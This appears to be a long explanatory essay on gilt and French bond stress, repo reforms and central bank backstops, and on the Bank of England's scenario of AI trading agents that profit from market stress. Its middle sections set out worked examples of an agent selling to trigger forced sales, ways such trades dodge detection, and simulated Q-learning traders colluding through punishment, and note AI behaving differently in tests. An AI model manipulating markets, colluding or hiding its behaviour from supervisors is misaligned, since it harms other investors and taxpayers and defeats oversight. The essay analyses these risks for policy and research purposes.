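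If lenders are calm, they charge 3%. The state then owes £103 billion, which it can pay even in a bad year. But suppose lenders expect a default in a bad year. To earn 3% on average they need a repayment R such that

0.9R + 0.1 × 60 = 103

which gives R of £107.8 billion, or a yield of 7.8%. In a bad year the state cannot pay that much. It defaults, and the lenders' fear turns out to be correct. The state's finances are the same in both cases, and only the lenders' expectations differ.

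A state that could repay £110 billion in a bad year would survive the higher yield, so the fear of default would have no basis. One that could repay only £100 billion would default in a bad year even at 3%. Traders who drive up yields can therefore push a state into default only if its finances already lie between these two cases and the high yields last. If just a tenth of the state's debt came due that year, the same rise in yield would cost it about £0.5 billion instead of £4.8 billion. Long maturities give governments time, but that protection is weakening because governments around the world are issuing a larger share of their bonds at short maturities, as the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes.

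A state that borrows in its own currency has a further defence. The Bank of England can create pounds to buy gilts, so holders of ordinary gilts have little reason to fear a missed payment. They may instead fear inflation and a weaker pound. Calvo showed that this fear, too, can feed on itself, because lenders who expect inflation demand higher yields, which give the government more reason to let inflation shrink the debt.

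France cannot create euros. The European Central Bank (ECB) can, but it acts for the whole currency area and sets conditions. Investors worried about France can also move into German bonds without currency risk, so money can leave French debt very easily. The usual measure of that worry is the spread, the gap between French and German ten-year yields.

The ECB has designed two instruments to stop runs of this kind. Outright Monetary Transactions dates from 2012, after Mario Draghi, then ECB president, promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro. It allows unlimited purchases of bonds with up to three years left to run, but the country has to accept a formal rescue programme with conditions on its policies. The Transmission Protection Instrument, from 2022, covers bonds with up to ten years left. It requires no rescue programme, but the ECB must judge that the country follows sound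 policies, including the EU's budget rules, and that the country's own finances do not explain the rise in yields. That judgement is hardest when investors are worried about a budget deficit, as they were about France's in the autumn of 2026.

### French bonds in 2026

French debt still seemed fairly safe in June. The ten-year yield was 3.75% on 12 June, according to the Banque de France (2026), and the spread over Germany had widened by only 8 basis points since war began in the Middle East in February. By 23 October the yield had risen 130 basis points to 5.05%. The thirty-year gilt yield rose by the same amount in three trading days in September 2022. On 26 October the French spread reached 167 basis points, up from 92 at the ECB's September meeting, according to EconoTimes' *French Bond Premium Over Germany Reaches 167 Basis Points Before ECB Decision* (2026).

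Leveraged investors made the fall in French bond prices worse. On 5 October, Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund trade unwinds amplify French bond market rout* described funds rushing to exit crowded positions. The Bank of England said in its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that its conversations with the market suggested hedge funds cutting their leverage had contributed to the rise in French yields, alongside fiscal and political uncertainty. Drawing on the fuller text, Hedgeweek's *BoE targets hedge fund leverage with proposed gilt repo reforms* reported that losses on concentrated French positions also led some managers to reduce their exposure elsewhere, including in gilt repo. Leverage in French bonds remained high afterwards.

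This evidence is weaker than the evidence for 2022. Conversations with traders can establish that funds sold, but not how much of the fall the selling caused, and nobody has published an estimate based on individual trades. The Bank also found that little of the stress reached other markets and that gilts traded normally. *French repo market remains stable despite hedge fund bond sell-off*, another Hedgeweek report, suggests one reason the damage was limited, which is that funds could still borrow against their bonds, so those that wanted to keep them could. There is no public sign that AI agents took part.

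The structure of the market is still fragile. Vamvakidis and Wu see a growing risk that weak public finances and leveraged bond trades will make each other worse. Calvo's run and the LDI spiral would then combine, as doubts about the budget cause losses, the losses force funds to sell, and the higher yields make the budget worse. Sarah Breeden, who now holds Cunliffe's old post, described the new holders of government bonds as "price-sensitive, leveraged, international", according to HedgeCo.Net's *Bank of England's Breeden Warned Hedge Funds' Growing Bond-Market Role Raises Spillover Risk* (2026). The same funds often hold bonds in several countries, so a loss in one market can lead to sales in another where nothing has gone wrong.

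### Buffers, loans, haircuts and clearing

LDI funds are much safer than they were. Most are based in Ireland and Luxembourg, whose regulators have since 2024 required sterling LDI funds to hold enough capital to survive a 300-basis-point rise in yields. Such a rise would lower the price of the thirty-year gilt in the table, which yields 4%, by 37%. A fund holding that gilt would need capital of at least 37% of the value of its gilts, limiting its leverage to about 2.7. Funds with longer bonds have to borrow less.

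The rule had its first serious test in the spring of 2026, when war in the Middle East drove up yields. The Bank reported in July that hedge funds had amplified the moves in gilt yields by cutting their leverage, but that the market had absorbed the selling, partly because LDI funds had become more resilient. One episode is limited evidence, and this time the selling pressure came from hedge funds, which the rule does not cover.

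The Bank has also built the lending tool it lacked in 2022. Its Contingent Non-Bank Financial Institution Repo Facility, which opened to applicants in January 2025, can lend cash against gilts directly to insurers, pension schemes and LDI funds, but not to hedge funds, when the gilt market is in severe trouble. A pension scheme could borrow against its own gilts and pass the cash to its LDI fund as new capital, which would lower the fund's leverage. The Bank decides when to open the facility, and the cash can still arrive too late if trustees are slow to act.

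Hedge funds are now the Bank's main concern in this market. Their borrowing against gilts reached a record of nearly £100 billion in November 2025, and a small number of mostly American-managed funds accounted for most of it, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The funds have to renew these loans very often. Their borrowing has fallen somewhat since July 2026 but remains high by past standards. British regulators have little direct power over funds managed abroad, so the Bank is looking at the terms on which dealers lend to them.

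One of those terms is the haircut, the difference between the value of a bond and the amount a lender will lend against it. A 2% haircut caps leverage at 50, the level in the earlier repo example. Without a haircut, the loan terms don't limit leverage. Hedgeweek reports that large hedge funds, pension funds and LDI funds had a disproportionate share of the loans without haircuts, and that several smaller banks applied no haircut to any of their gilt repo. A minimum haircut would limit leverage wherever the fund was based.

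Central clearing shifts the risk of a default to a clearing house, which stands between borrower and lender, owes each what the other had promised, and collects margin from both. It can also cancel out a dealer's offsetting loans, which leaves the dealer with more room to trade. The Bank estimates that more clearing could free up to £19 billion of capacity in normal times and £24 billion under stress. That £24 billion is almost half of the sales that LDI managers feared on 26 September 2022, so it would have helped but not absorbed them all.

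Market participants have objected to both minimum haircuts and compulsory clearing. *Enhancing the resilience of the gilt repo market* (2026) summarises 40 responses to the Bank's proposals. Most respondents opposed minimum haircuts, especially ones that ignored risk, because these would make borrowing more expensive and could drive business into derivatives that do the same job. Some argued that compulsory clearing would have made the 2022 crisis worse. Clearing houses raise margin when prices become volatile and require part of it in cash, so pension funds would have had to sell even more gilts. In 2022 some dealers let clients pay late, whereas a clearing house would have treated a missed payment as a default.

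The last objection is strong because it concerns the spiral that the reform is meant to prevent. The Bank replied that LDI funds now have larger buffers and would cope better with margin calls. It also noted that opponents had given few figures for the costs they described. The case for minimum haircuts seems easier to make, because they limit leverage before a crisis begins, while much of the effect of clearing comes during one. But a minimum haircut that rose automatically with volatility would have the same flaw as rising margin.

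Neither reform is in force in Britain. A Bank official said in June that the Bank would not copy the American clearing mandate wholesale and would calculate any minimum haircut across a client's whole portfolio (Pielichata, *We won't copy UST clearing mandate wholesale in UK*, 2026). Matt Roberts-Sklar of the Bank said on 30 November that it would set out its preferred package in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Bank of England considers new safeguards for gilt repo market*, 2026). Rules would follow after that.

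The United States is further ahead on clearing. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the markets regulator, adopted a rule in 2023 that requires firms to clear most Treasury trades with professional counterparties. In February 2025 it postponed the deadlines by a year, to 31 December 2026 for purchases and sales and 30 June 2027 for repo. In late November 2026, Hedgeweek still gave June 2027 as the repo date.

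### Does support invite a test?

Investors who expect a central bank to rescue the market have less reason to keep spare cash. This moral hazard, as economists call it, is the usual objection to such support. The Irish Times' *ECB at critical point in advance of strategic reshuffle of key personnel* (2026) argues that the ECB can protect stability only so far as it does not encourage such behaviour. *The ECB Does Not Want to Help France* (2026) reported that in mid-October the ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, did not want to intervene in the French market and put the responsibility on France. A week earlier, the French finance minister, Roland Lescure, had said that the turbulence did not yet call for the ECB's emergency instrument and that the aim was to avoid that point, according to trend.at's *Frankreich derzeit kein Fall für ein EZB-Notprogramm* (2026). The spread was then about 150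 basis points and kept rising.

The economist Robin Brooks doubts the ECB's reluctance. He argued on 25 October that it would certainly rescue France if things got bad enough, and that it would invent another instrument if the 2022 one did not fit. Brooks (2026), in *How the ECB Will Help France*, regards such rescues as a mistake, because a country that can never default has little reason to control its spending. If he is right about the rescue, traders can learn little from the published conditions and should try to guess how high the spread can go before the ECB gives in.

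Traders can exploit that guess by selling early, expecting other investors to panic before help comes, or by buying just before it comes. When the Bank of England stepped in on 28 September 2022, the thirty-year yield fell by more than 100 basis points in a day. The gilt in the table gains 18% when its yield falls from 5% to 4%, so anyone still betting on lower prices would have lost heavily. A trader who had foreseen the announcement could have made money as prices fell and again as they rose.

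An AI agent might be good at this kind of guess. Alexander and colleagues list what the Bank watched when it set its prices: changes in yields over one to three days, the gap between dealers' bids and offers, how much investors had tried to sell in the previous auction, and private reports from the market. An agent could track the public measures continuously and compare them with 2022. But it would not see the private reports, which seem to have mattered most, and it would have only one earlier intervention of this kind to learn from.

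Central banks could respond by keeping their plans vague, but that would make a run of the kind Calvo described harder to stop, because a firm promise to buy removes the fear that drives up yields. Spanish and Italian spreads fell sharply after the ECB announced its 2012 instrument, although it bought no bonds under it. If lenders doubt the promise, it protects less and the central bank may have to buy. In 2022 the Bank compromised by disclosing the quantity and the end date but keeping the price secret, so investors knew that help was available but not at what price. Traders therefore had little to gain from selling to the Bank for a quick profit. This approach would not have stopped someone from betting on lower prices before the Bank stepped in, since that bet makes money as prices fall.

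Purchases are therefore a poor deterrent to a trader who wants to start a spiral, and limits on leverage are a better one. If leveraged holders can withstand a 300 basis point rise in yields, a trader has to move prices much further before anyone must sell, which makes the attempt more expensive. The profit also depends on how far the trader's own trades move prices, a calculation relevant to the Bank's scenario of AI that profits from market stress. By the evening of Monday 26 September 2022, the news had already driven yields up by more than 80 basis points in two days, so a modest amount of extra selling by a trader might have been enough to bring some funds to their limits.

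## The Bank of England's scenario of AI that profits from market stress

Some hedge funds made large profits as gilt prices fell in September 2022, although they had not caused the fall. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee wrote in *Financial Stability in Focus* that if firms let advanced AI models trade with more autonomy, the models could find weaknesses in other firms' strategies and exploit them in ways that start or amplify price moves. The models "might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and then act to make such events more likely.

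The Committee gave the scenario only a few lines and attached no probability to it. It said autonomous trading models did not yet appear to be in widespread use, and firms described only 2% of the AI uses they reported in 2024 as fully autonomous. Trading firms and hedge funds gave the Bank several reasons for holding back. A model that only predicts prices needs a long record of prices, but one that also decides when to trade, how much, and how to respond to other traders needs far more data, and good data are scarce in many markets. The Bank said data are plentiful for shares, currencies and exchange-traded derivatives. Those derivatives include gilt futures, but gilts themselves trade largely through dealers, and neither market has had many crises for a model to learn from. A model trained in calm conditions may behave unpredictably in a crisis, and its owner would be the first to lose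 money.

A system can also profit from stress without causing it. For example, a fund that keeps spare cash and buys gilts from forced sellers earns money in a crisis and makes the crisis milder. The Committee's scenario requires that the system's own orders make stress more likely, and that its training or reasoning connect those orders with the later profit.

### Val and Flo

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Committee, had worked through the reasoning eleven months earlier in a speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). In the speech, which he called an extended thought experiment, he imagined two trading systems named Val and Flo. Both were built on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of many internal connections.

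Val trades on value, estimating what a bond should cost given everything known about the economy and buying when the market price is lower. Hall expected such a system to beat human rivals in calm markets, attract their capital and make prices more accurate. He also expected it to make the market more fragile, because returns shrink as more money follows one strategy, and each fund then needs more leverage to maintain them. Hall had seen this as a young trader in the 1990s, when banks and funds hired mathematicians to trade in the style of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel laureates among its founders. The fund almost collapsed after Russia's financial crisis in 1998, and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue.

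Flo trades on predictions of who will have to buy or sell, regardless of what an asset is worth. If a gilt is already cheap but Flo predicts that a pension fund will sell more of it, Flo sells too, which pushes the price further below its fair value. High-frequency trading algorithms already do something similar over very short periods, for example by sending small orders to see how other traders respond.

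A sudden shift in supply and demand hurts Val, but Flo can gain from it. Hall asked why Flo would not then act to make such shifts larger or more likely. At the extreme, Flo would learn that instability offers the biggest profits, and it would amplify any outside shock. This incentive might stay hidden on a normal day.

Months of harmless trading would therefore be little evidence that Flo was safe. Hall wanted firms to test such systems in simulated crises and alongside other learning programs, and to keep testing them after deployment, because their behaviour can change as they learn. He suggested training them on regulators' rule books, then checking whether a system had learned to treat compliance as a goal in itself or only to avoid getting caught.

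Hall did not think the danger was close, and said the risks came from systems that firms might build in future, not from anything he was seeing in the market. Human traders already have Flo's incentive, and rules against market abuse restrain them. He also cited a survey by the Dutch markets regulator, which found that firms trading with their own money used machine learning widely but relied on fairly simple statistical methods.

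Hall's question about Flo leaves out the cost of moving a market, which can easily exceed the profit. The question also covers both making an existing shock worse and making shocks more likely. Most of his argument is about the former, whereas the Committee's 2025 warning is about the latter, which is harder to do at a profit.

### What officials added in 2026

Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank disagreed in a letter that the committee published on 16 April 2026. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank was running scenario analysis and simulations, and that the tests would focus on herding.

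Sarah Breeden's June speech, "Agents of change", also focused more on similar behaviour among agents than on systems that seek out stress. Breeden warned that agents responding alike to the same trigger could amplify volatility, especially if their objectives drifted from their original goals or from those of public policy. A firm could detect drift from an agent's original goals by comparing its behaviour with its instructions, but this check would not flag Flo, because making a profit is what its owners ask it to do.

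One of Breeden's suggestions, that agents' objectives might include public policy goals, does address Flo. It is difficult to turn "do not make a crisis more likely" into a number that developers can use in training, because no single trade on an ordinary day has a measurable effect on the chance of a crisis. She also raised the idea of a control to limit or stop trading across a whole market, and cited evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use. If trading agents did the same, Hall's simulated crises would miss some dangerous agents. Breeden thought agentic trading could spread quickly, but her most immediate concern was cyber attacks.

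Hall returned to the subject on 11 November in "Principals and Agents", which the Bank of England's *Speeches* page lists as a talk to a quantitative finance workshop. Economists use the phrase for the problem of delegating a task to someone whose aims may differ from one's own. Jakubowski reported that Hall warned of collusion, volatility and a loss of liquidity, all of which had appeared in his 2024 thought experiment. By the time of the speech, however, retail brokers were connecting AI agents to live accounts.

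The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* followed on 26 November. The Committee said that agents had become more sophisticated since July and that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control them, both individually and in groups. It concluded that cyber and operational risks had become a more prominent threat to financial stability. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Committee also warned that many agents responding to similar information or interacting across firms could amplify volatility and liquidity pressures.

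Between 2024 and 2026 these officials became more confident that capable agents exist and are hard to control. None put a probability or a date on the scenario of AI that seeks out market stress, and none reported a case of it.

### When the trade would pay

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI agent takes a derivative position that gains £500,000 for every basis point that gilt yields rise. It then sells £1 billion of gilts, which raises yields by 2 basis points. The whole operation costs £2 million. If nobody else reacts, the derivative earns £1 million and the agent loses £1 million overall.

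Now suppose that each basis point forces leveraged holders into sales that raise yields by a further f basis points. As in the spiral of 2022, each round of sales sets off a smaller one as long as f is below 1, and the total rise is

2/(1 − f)

The agent's profit is then

£500,000 × 2/(1 − f) − £2 million

| f | Rise in yields (basis points) | Gain on the derivative | Profit after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
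| 0 | 2 | £1 million | −£1 million |
| 0.5 | 4 | £2 million | 0 |
| 0.75 | 8 | £4 million | £2 million |
| 0.9 | 20 | £10 million | £8 million |

This f is the same quantity as k(L − 1) in the account of the gilt crisis. If £1 of forced sales lowers the value of the funds' gilts by 50p, f is 0.5 when the funds' leverage is 2 and 0.75 when it is 2.5. The estimate that forced selling caused half of the fall in 2022 also implies an f of about 0.5, and the agent only breaks even at that level.

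That estimate is an average over a crisis, but f changes from day to day. In a calm market, funds can easily meet the margin calls that follow a rise of 2 basis points, so f is close to zero. As holders approach their limits, f increases. An agent that sells into a crisis already under way is therefore much more likely to succeed than one that tries to start a crisis, which makes Hall's main version of the danger more plausible than the Committee's.

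But suppose the agent cannot tell whether f is 0 or 0.9. It loses £1 million in the first case and gains £8 million in the second, so the trade is profitable on average if the chance of the second is better than one in nine. An agent trained only to raise average profit would make the trade at those odds. If yields stayed 20 basis points higher, the government would pay an extra £200 million a year on £100 billion of new debt, but the agent's reward would not include that cost.

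### Friedman's objection

Milton Friedman (1953), in *The Case for Flexible Exchange Rates*, argued that calling speculation destabilising is much the same as saying that speculators lose money. Speculators profit by buying when a price is low, which raises it, and selling when it is high, which lowers it, so the price swings less. Those who do the opposite make the swings larger, but they lose money and eventually have to stop. If Friedman is right, a trading agent that keeps making profits is probably steadying the market.

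Like Friedman's speculator, the agent in the example sells high and buys low. It opens its derivative position before prices fall and closes it afterwards with a purchase that supports the market. But the agent pays to create the price swing it profits from, while Friedman's speculator trades against swings that other people cause.

The AI profits from holders who have to sell near the bottom. Friedman conceded that professionals might make money on average while a changing group of amateurs lost more, although he saw no reason to expect it. Leverage is one reason to expect it, because a fund facing a margin call has to sell at a low price to satisfy its lender, however experienced its manager is.

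*Predatory Trading*, by Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen (2005), models how traders can profit from market stress. When one large trader has to sell, others who know about it sell at the same time and buy back later, so the price falls further than it would from the forced sale alone. In the model, a trader can also profit by triggering another trader's crisis, which is close to the Committee's scenario but with people instead of AI.

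### Why a round trip normally earns nothing

The example seems to have a loophole, because the agent could make its derivative position ten times as large and earn £10 million from the same 2 basis point move without any forced sellers.

Gur Huberman and Werner Stanzl's *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (2004) shows when schemes like this cannot succeed. It studies round trips, series of trades that leave a trader with the same holdings as at the start. A trader cannot expect to profit from the effect of its own orders on the price over a round trip if the lasting effect of each trade is proportional to its size, with the same proportion for purchases and sales and at all times. Temporary effects need not meet these conditions, and usually just make trading more expensive.

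Suppose the agent's derivative is equivalent to having sold £617 million of the ten-year bond described at the start. A £1 billion holding of that bond gains or loses £810,000 for each basis point change in its yield. Other traders keep the bond and derivative markets in line, so selling £1 billion in either market raises yields in both by 2 basis points, and buying it back lowers them by the same amount. The table gives yields in basis points above their starting level.

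| Step | Average yield during the trade | Yield afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Open the derivative position | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Sell £1 billion of bonds | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Close the derivative position | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Buy the bonds back | 1.0 | 0 |

The agent gains 2 basis points, or £1 million, on the derivative. It loses £1 million on the bonds because it sells them at a yield 1.2 basis points higher than the yield at which it buys them back. The selling price is low because opening the derivative had already pushed it down. With a derivative ten times the size, the gain and the loss would each be £10 million, so they would still cancel out. The first version of the example did not show this because it fixed the cost at £2 million whatever the size of the position.

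To profit, the agent needs leveraged holders who sell as prices fall and do not buy back as prices recover. If they bought back just as readily, each of the agent's trades would move the price more, in both directions, and the round trip would still earn nothing. Margin calls produce this one-sided selling, because a lender can force a fund to sell but nobody forces it to buy back afterwards. If f is 0.5 during the agent's sale of bonds and zero during the other three steps, yields rise by 4 basis points during the sale, and the agent makes about £1.8 million before fees.

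Price impact may also not be proportional to trade size. Suppose four small sales lower a bond's price by £1 each, while a single purchase of the same total size raises it by only £2. A trader can sell in small pieces and buy everything back at once. If each trade takes place halfway between the prices before and after it, the trader sells at an average of £2 below the starting price and buys at £3 below, gaining £1 per bond. This would work again only if other traders kept reacting in the same way. Citigroup found a different mismatch in 2004, when its purchases of futures raised bond prices but dealers' firm bids stayed in place while it sold bonds.

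### Size, exit, detection and rivals

The sale in the example is larger than the combined holdings of all agent accounts at Robinhood, even on a generous estimate of $700 million. Only a bank or a large fund could make a sale that size, and it would also have to finance the derivative. Borrowing would help, but it would expose the agent to the same danger as its victims. If good news lowers yields by 10 basis points before the forced selling starts, the derivative loses £5 million, and the agent may face a margin call too.

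Closing the position in time is even harder. The agent can buy easily while forced sellers are still selling, but nobody knows when they will finish or when a central bank will step in. If yields fell as they did on the day the Bank of England announced its purchases in 2022, the agent would lose more than £50 million on its derivative, more than 25 times the profit at an f of 0.75.

The agent also has to estimate f, which is not published. A bank that lends to hedge funds sees some of their leverage, and in 2022 a few managers accounted for most of the LDI sector's sales. An outsider would have to guess from prices. A program that learned by trial and error would lose £1 million on each attempt in a calm market, so it would learn to stop trying. It could learn the strategy only during a real crisis or in a simulator that included forced sellers. A language-model agent could instead work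 out the plan from published accounts of 2022, so "might learn" in the Committee's warning need not mean learning from its own trades.

Detection could also lead to a fine. Citigroup's was £13.96 million, and a one-in-seven chance of a similar fine has an expected cost of about £2 million, enough to cancel out the profit. This risk deters an agent only if its instructions or its reward take fines into account. The person running the trading desk might fear for their career, but training on daily profit would not teach a program to avoid a penalty that arrives a year later.

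Supervisors might also struggle to understand what they had found. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve's annual symposium at Jackson Hole, Brunnermeier (2026) argues that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to interpret the agents' decisions. He concludes that outsiders could not verify an agent's objectives. Supervisors would therefore find it hard to establish intent. Opaque decisions would be less of an obstacle to spotting the trades, since a large bet on falling prices followed by a large sale looks suspicious whether a person or an AI made the trades.

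Rivals could stop the scheme or make it worse. A fund with spare cash that sees gilts fall without news has good reason to buy them, which lowers f. In 2022, however, some hedge funds seem to have held back in the hope of lower prices. Rivals running the same strategy would also sell, so yields would rise further than one agent could push them. But all of them would later have to buy to close their positions, and the others might already have driven prices back up before the slowest bought.

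The scenario is most credible for a large, well-financed agent that acts during an existing shock, when many leveraged holders are near their limits and few investors are willing to buy.

### Faster crises that nobody plans

Jon Danielsson, of the London School of Economics, and Andreas Uthemann, of the Bank of Canada, think that AI could make crises worse even if no system tries to cause one. In *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2025), they argue that financial firms pursue profit most of the time but survival in a crisis. When a shock hits, a firm must decide whether to stay in the market or leave. A firm that stays, and perhaps buys assets that have become cheap, helps to steady prices. But if other firms are about to sell, it does better to sell before them.

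Another invented example shows how little fear is needed. A fund that stays loses nothing if the others stay and £10 million if they sell. A fund that sells loses £1 million if the others stay, because it has sold for no good reason, and £6 million if they sell as well. Let p be the chance that the others sell. Staying then costs 10p on average, in millions of pounds, and selling costs

1 × (1 − p) + 6p = 1 + 5p

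Selling is the better choice once p exceeds 0.2, so the fund should sell even when it thinks the others will probably stay. Its sale then gives the others a reason to raise their own estimates of p. Each firm's decision to sell makes selling more attractive to the rest, which economists call strategic complementarity.

The selling in September 2022 built up over several days, while fund managers talked to pension trustees, lenders and the Bank of England. AI systems that use the same data and estimate p similarly could all decide to sell within minutes. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to absorb small shocks well, because systems that judge a shock to be minor will stay in the market and buy. They think markets could become calmer most of the time but suffer more intense crises.

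Danielsson's (2025) slides *AI and financial stability*, which draw on this work, list the objectives that firms give to AI as a separate source of systemic risk. A profit-seeking agent like Flo could exploit the run that Danielsson and Uthemann describe. In the example above, it would only have to lead other systems to estimate that p had risen above 0.2, and a large sale at the right moment might do that without forcing anyone to sell.

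If a crisis lasts only hours, a central bank has little time to design a response like the Bank of England's in 2022. Danielsson and Uthemann have proposed facilities that open automatically once the market meets preset conditions. These would act quickly and reassure investors who knew about them, but a trader could push prices down to the trigger and buy just before the central bank did. Brunnermeier also favours simpler and more robust rules for central banks, with less deliberate ambiguity, because he thinks agents may come to read officials better than officials can read agents. In 2022 the Bank kept some ambiguity by not disclosing the highest prices it would pay. It is unclear how well that would work against an agent able to infer those prices from each day's accepted offers.

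Nobody has observed such a crisis, which is the simplest objection to these arguments. Hall told the Treasury Committee on 15 October 2025 that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He named herding and closer links between important markets, such as gilt trading, as things to watch, and said that part of the job was to ask whether the Bank might be wrong. His evidence is a good guide to the 2025 market, but autonomous trading was still rare then, so it is less useful for judging what would happen if such trading spread. Another reason for caution is that, as Hall said in 2024, an incentive to amplify shocks may not show until a shock arrives.

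AI could also remove some of the conditions that a run depends on. The Financial Policy Committee said in 2025 that leveraged firms might use it to manage risk better, so fewer of them would be unprepared for a fall in prices. Investment managers might use it to build more varied portfolios for their clients, so they would be less likely to sell the same assets at the same time.

Even the speed that worries Danielsson and Uthemann could help in some places. In 2022 many pension schemes had enough assets to support their LDI funds but could not move the money in time. An agent authorised to transfer collateral within minutes would have made some of the forced sales unnecessary, if trustees had been willing to authorise it beforehand.

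## Simulated traders that learn to collude and manipulate prices

A program that learns by trial and error would lose money almost every time it tried to start a crisis in a calm market, so it would have to practise in a simulated one. Researchers have built many simulated markets to see how trading programs that learn affect prices and each other. In several of them, the programs colluded or manipulated prices, although their designers had told them only to make a profit. The best-known experiments are by Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School and Yan Ji of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

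### What two speculators gain by holding back

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulate a market for a single asset, extending a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle. In each round of trading, a few speculators learn what the asset is worth and decide how much to buy or sell. Noise traders place random orders, much as real investors trade when they need cash. A market maker sees the total of these orders, but not who sent them, and sets the price. Long-term investors, who ignore news about the asset's value, also trade.

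Speculators in this market face a dilemma because the more they buy, the higher the price they all pay. Suppose only two speculators know that a bond is worth £1 more than its current price, and every million bonds they buy raises the price by 1p. Both pay the price that results from their combined orders. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the noise traders.

| | Bonds each buys | Rise in price | Profit for each |
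|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 33.3 million | 66.7p | £11.1 million |
| Both hold back | 25 million | 50p | £12.5 million |
| One holds back, the other cheats | 25 million and 37.5 million | 62.5p | £9.4 million and £14.1 million |

When the two speculators compete, neither can earn more by changing only its own order. If they collude by both placing smaller orders, each earns 12.5% more, which is the most a cartel of two could make. But each could then earn another 12.5% by cheating, so the collusion lasts only if something deters them. Collusion also makes the price less accurate, because it reflects only half of the good news instead of two-thirds.

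### The Q-learning update

The speculators in the experiments are Q-learners, a simple kind of reinforcement-learning program. A Q-learner keeps a table with one number, Q(s, x), for each combination of a situation s and an action x. Here the situation includes the news about the asset's value and the previous price, and the action is the size of an order. The number is the program's estimate of all the profit, now and later, that it will make by choosing x in situation s and acting well from then on. After each round, the program updates the entry for the action it took:

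new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [profit + ρ × highest Q(s′, x′)]

The square brackets contain the profit just earned plus the value of the best action x′ in the next situation, s′. The discount factor ρ, slightly below 1, makes later profits count less than immediate ones. The learning rate α is the weight given to the latest result. If α is 0.1, the new estimate is nine-tenths old estimate and one-tenth latest result.

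The program usually picks the action with the highest Q in its current situation. Occasionally it tries a random action in case its estimates are wrong, and it does so less often as training goes on. The formula has no term for other traders. Rivals affect the program only through its own profits and the prices it observes, and the programs cannot send each other messages.

### Collusion by threat

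*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a paper for a European Central Bank forum, compares the programs' profits with those of competing speculators and those of a perfect cartel. The programs earned more than competing speculators would when noise trading was low or high, but not at levels in between. The reasons for the higher profits differed between low and high noise trading.

With little noise, the programs learned to punish cheating. They cannot see each other's orders, only the last price. In the example, the price rises by 50p if both speculators hold back and by 62.5p if one of them cheats. After a 62.5p rise, the other speculator buys aggressively in the following rounds. The cheat gains £1.6 million at first, but then earns £1.4 million less in each round of competition than it would have under continued restraint. Two rounds of punishment therefore make cheating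 unprofitable, as long as the program gives future profits nearly as much weight as present ones. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy and had described it in human cartels decades before.

The threat of punishment sustains collusion only if speculators can detect cheating from the price. When noise traders typically move the price by 2p, an extra 12.5p caused by cheating is obvious. When they typically move it by 50p, a speculator that punished every surprising price would often do so when nobody had cheated, and one that ignored surprises would let its rival cheat. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of research on how markets work, adds that threats support collusion only when prices do not follow the asset's value too closely and the speculators' information advantage is not too large.

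### Collusion by bad luck

In a very noisy market the programs trade cautiously because they have learned the wrong lesson. Suppose that an aggressive order earns £52,000 half the time and loses £28,000 the other half, so it makes £12,000 on average, while a cautious order always makes £10,000. The program's estimates of both are correct, α is 0.1, and later rounds don't matter. If the next aggressive order loses money, its estimate becomes

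0.9 × £12,000 + 0.1 × (−£28,000) = £8,000

This estimate of £8,000 is less than £10,000, so the program switches to cautious orders. If the aggressive order had made money instead, the estimate would have risen to £16,000, which is also wrong, but the program would have kept placing aggressive orders and the later results would have corrected it. The £8,000 estimate stays wrong because the program has stopped placing the orders that would correct it. As its random experiments become rarer, the program may never return to aggressive orders.

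The economists call this "artificial stupidity", and they call the price-trigger strategy "artificial intelligence". When all the speculators have the same bias, they hold back and each profits from the others' caution. According to the review, the bias also survives in markets where prices are already accurate. A lower learning rate would weaken the bias, but the program would also learn more slowly. With α at 0.01, the loss in the example would lower the estimate only to £11,600, and the program would keep trading aggressively.

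Goldstein reports that collusion came with lower liquidity and less informative prices under both mechanisms. In a government bond market, yields would then react too little to news and investors would pay more to trade, which is harmful but much less severe than a crash.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion". He counted 322 uses of it and its variants in the paper and pointed out that colluding means having a secret agreement, while the abstract says there was none. His objection is sound for the programs that were merely unlucky, since nothing enforces their restraint. It is weaker for the programs that punish cheating, because they act as they would under an agreement and other traders lose as much as they would to a conspiracy.

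The difference affects how long the high profits would last. Yang (2025), discussing the paper at a workshop, asked whether the programs' behaviour matched a price-trigger equilibrium or an "experience-based" one, in which each trader's choices only have to look best given its own experience. A better-trained newcomer could make £14.1 million a round against a rival that was cautious by mistake and would not retaliate, but the advantage would last only one round if the rival had learned to punish.

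### Why profitable speculators can destabilise prices

Holding back makes prices move too little, but a speculator can also profit by making them move too much if other investors buy after rises and sell after falls. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann set out the theory in *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (1990). These other investors, called positive-feedback traders, may be chasing a trend, using orders that sell automatically after a fall, or meeting margin calls. The British pension funds that had to sell gilts in 2022 would be an example.

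A stripped-down version of the model takes two days. Good news will raise a bond's value by £1. The speculators know it today and everyone else learns it tomorrow. Write p₁ for how far the price has risen by the end of today and p₂ for how far it has risen by tomorrow. Feedback traders respond tomorrow to today's rise, and for every £1 of it their buying adds b pounds to the price:

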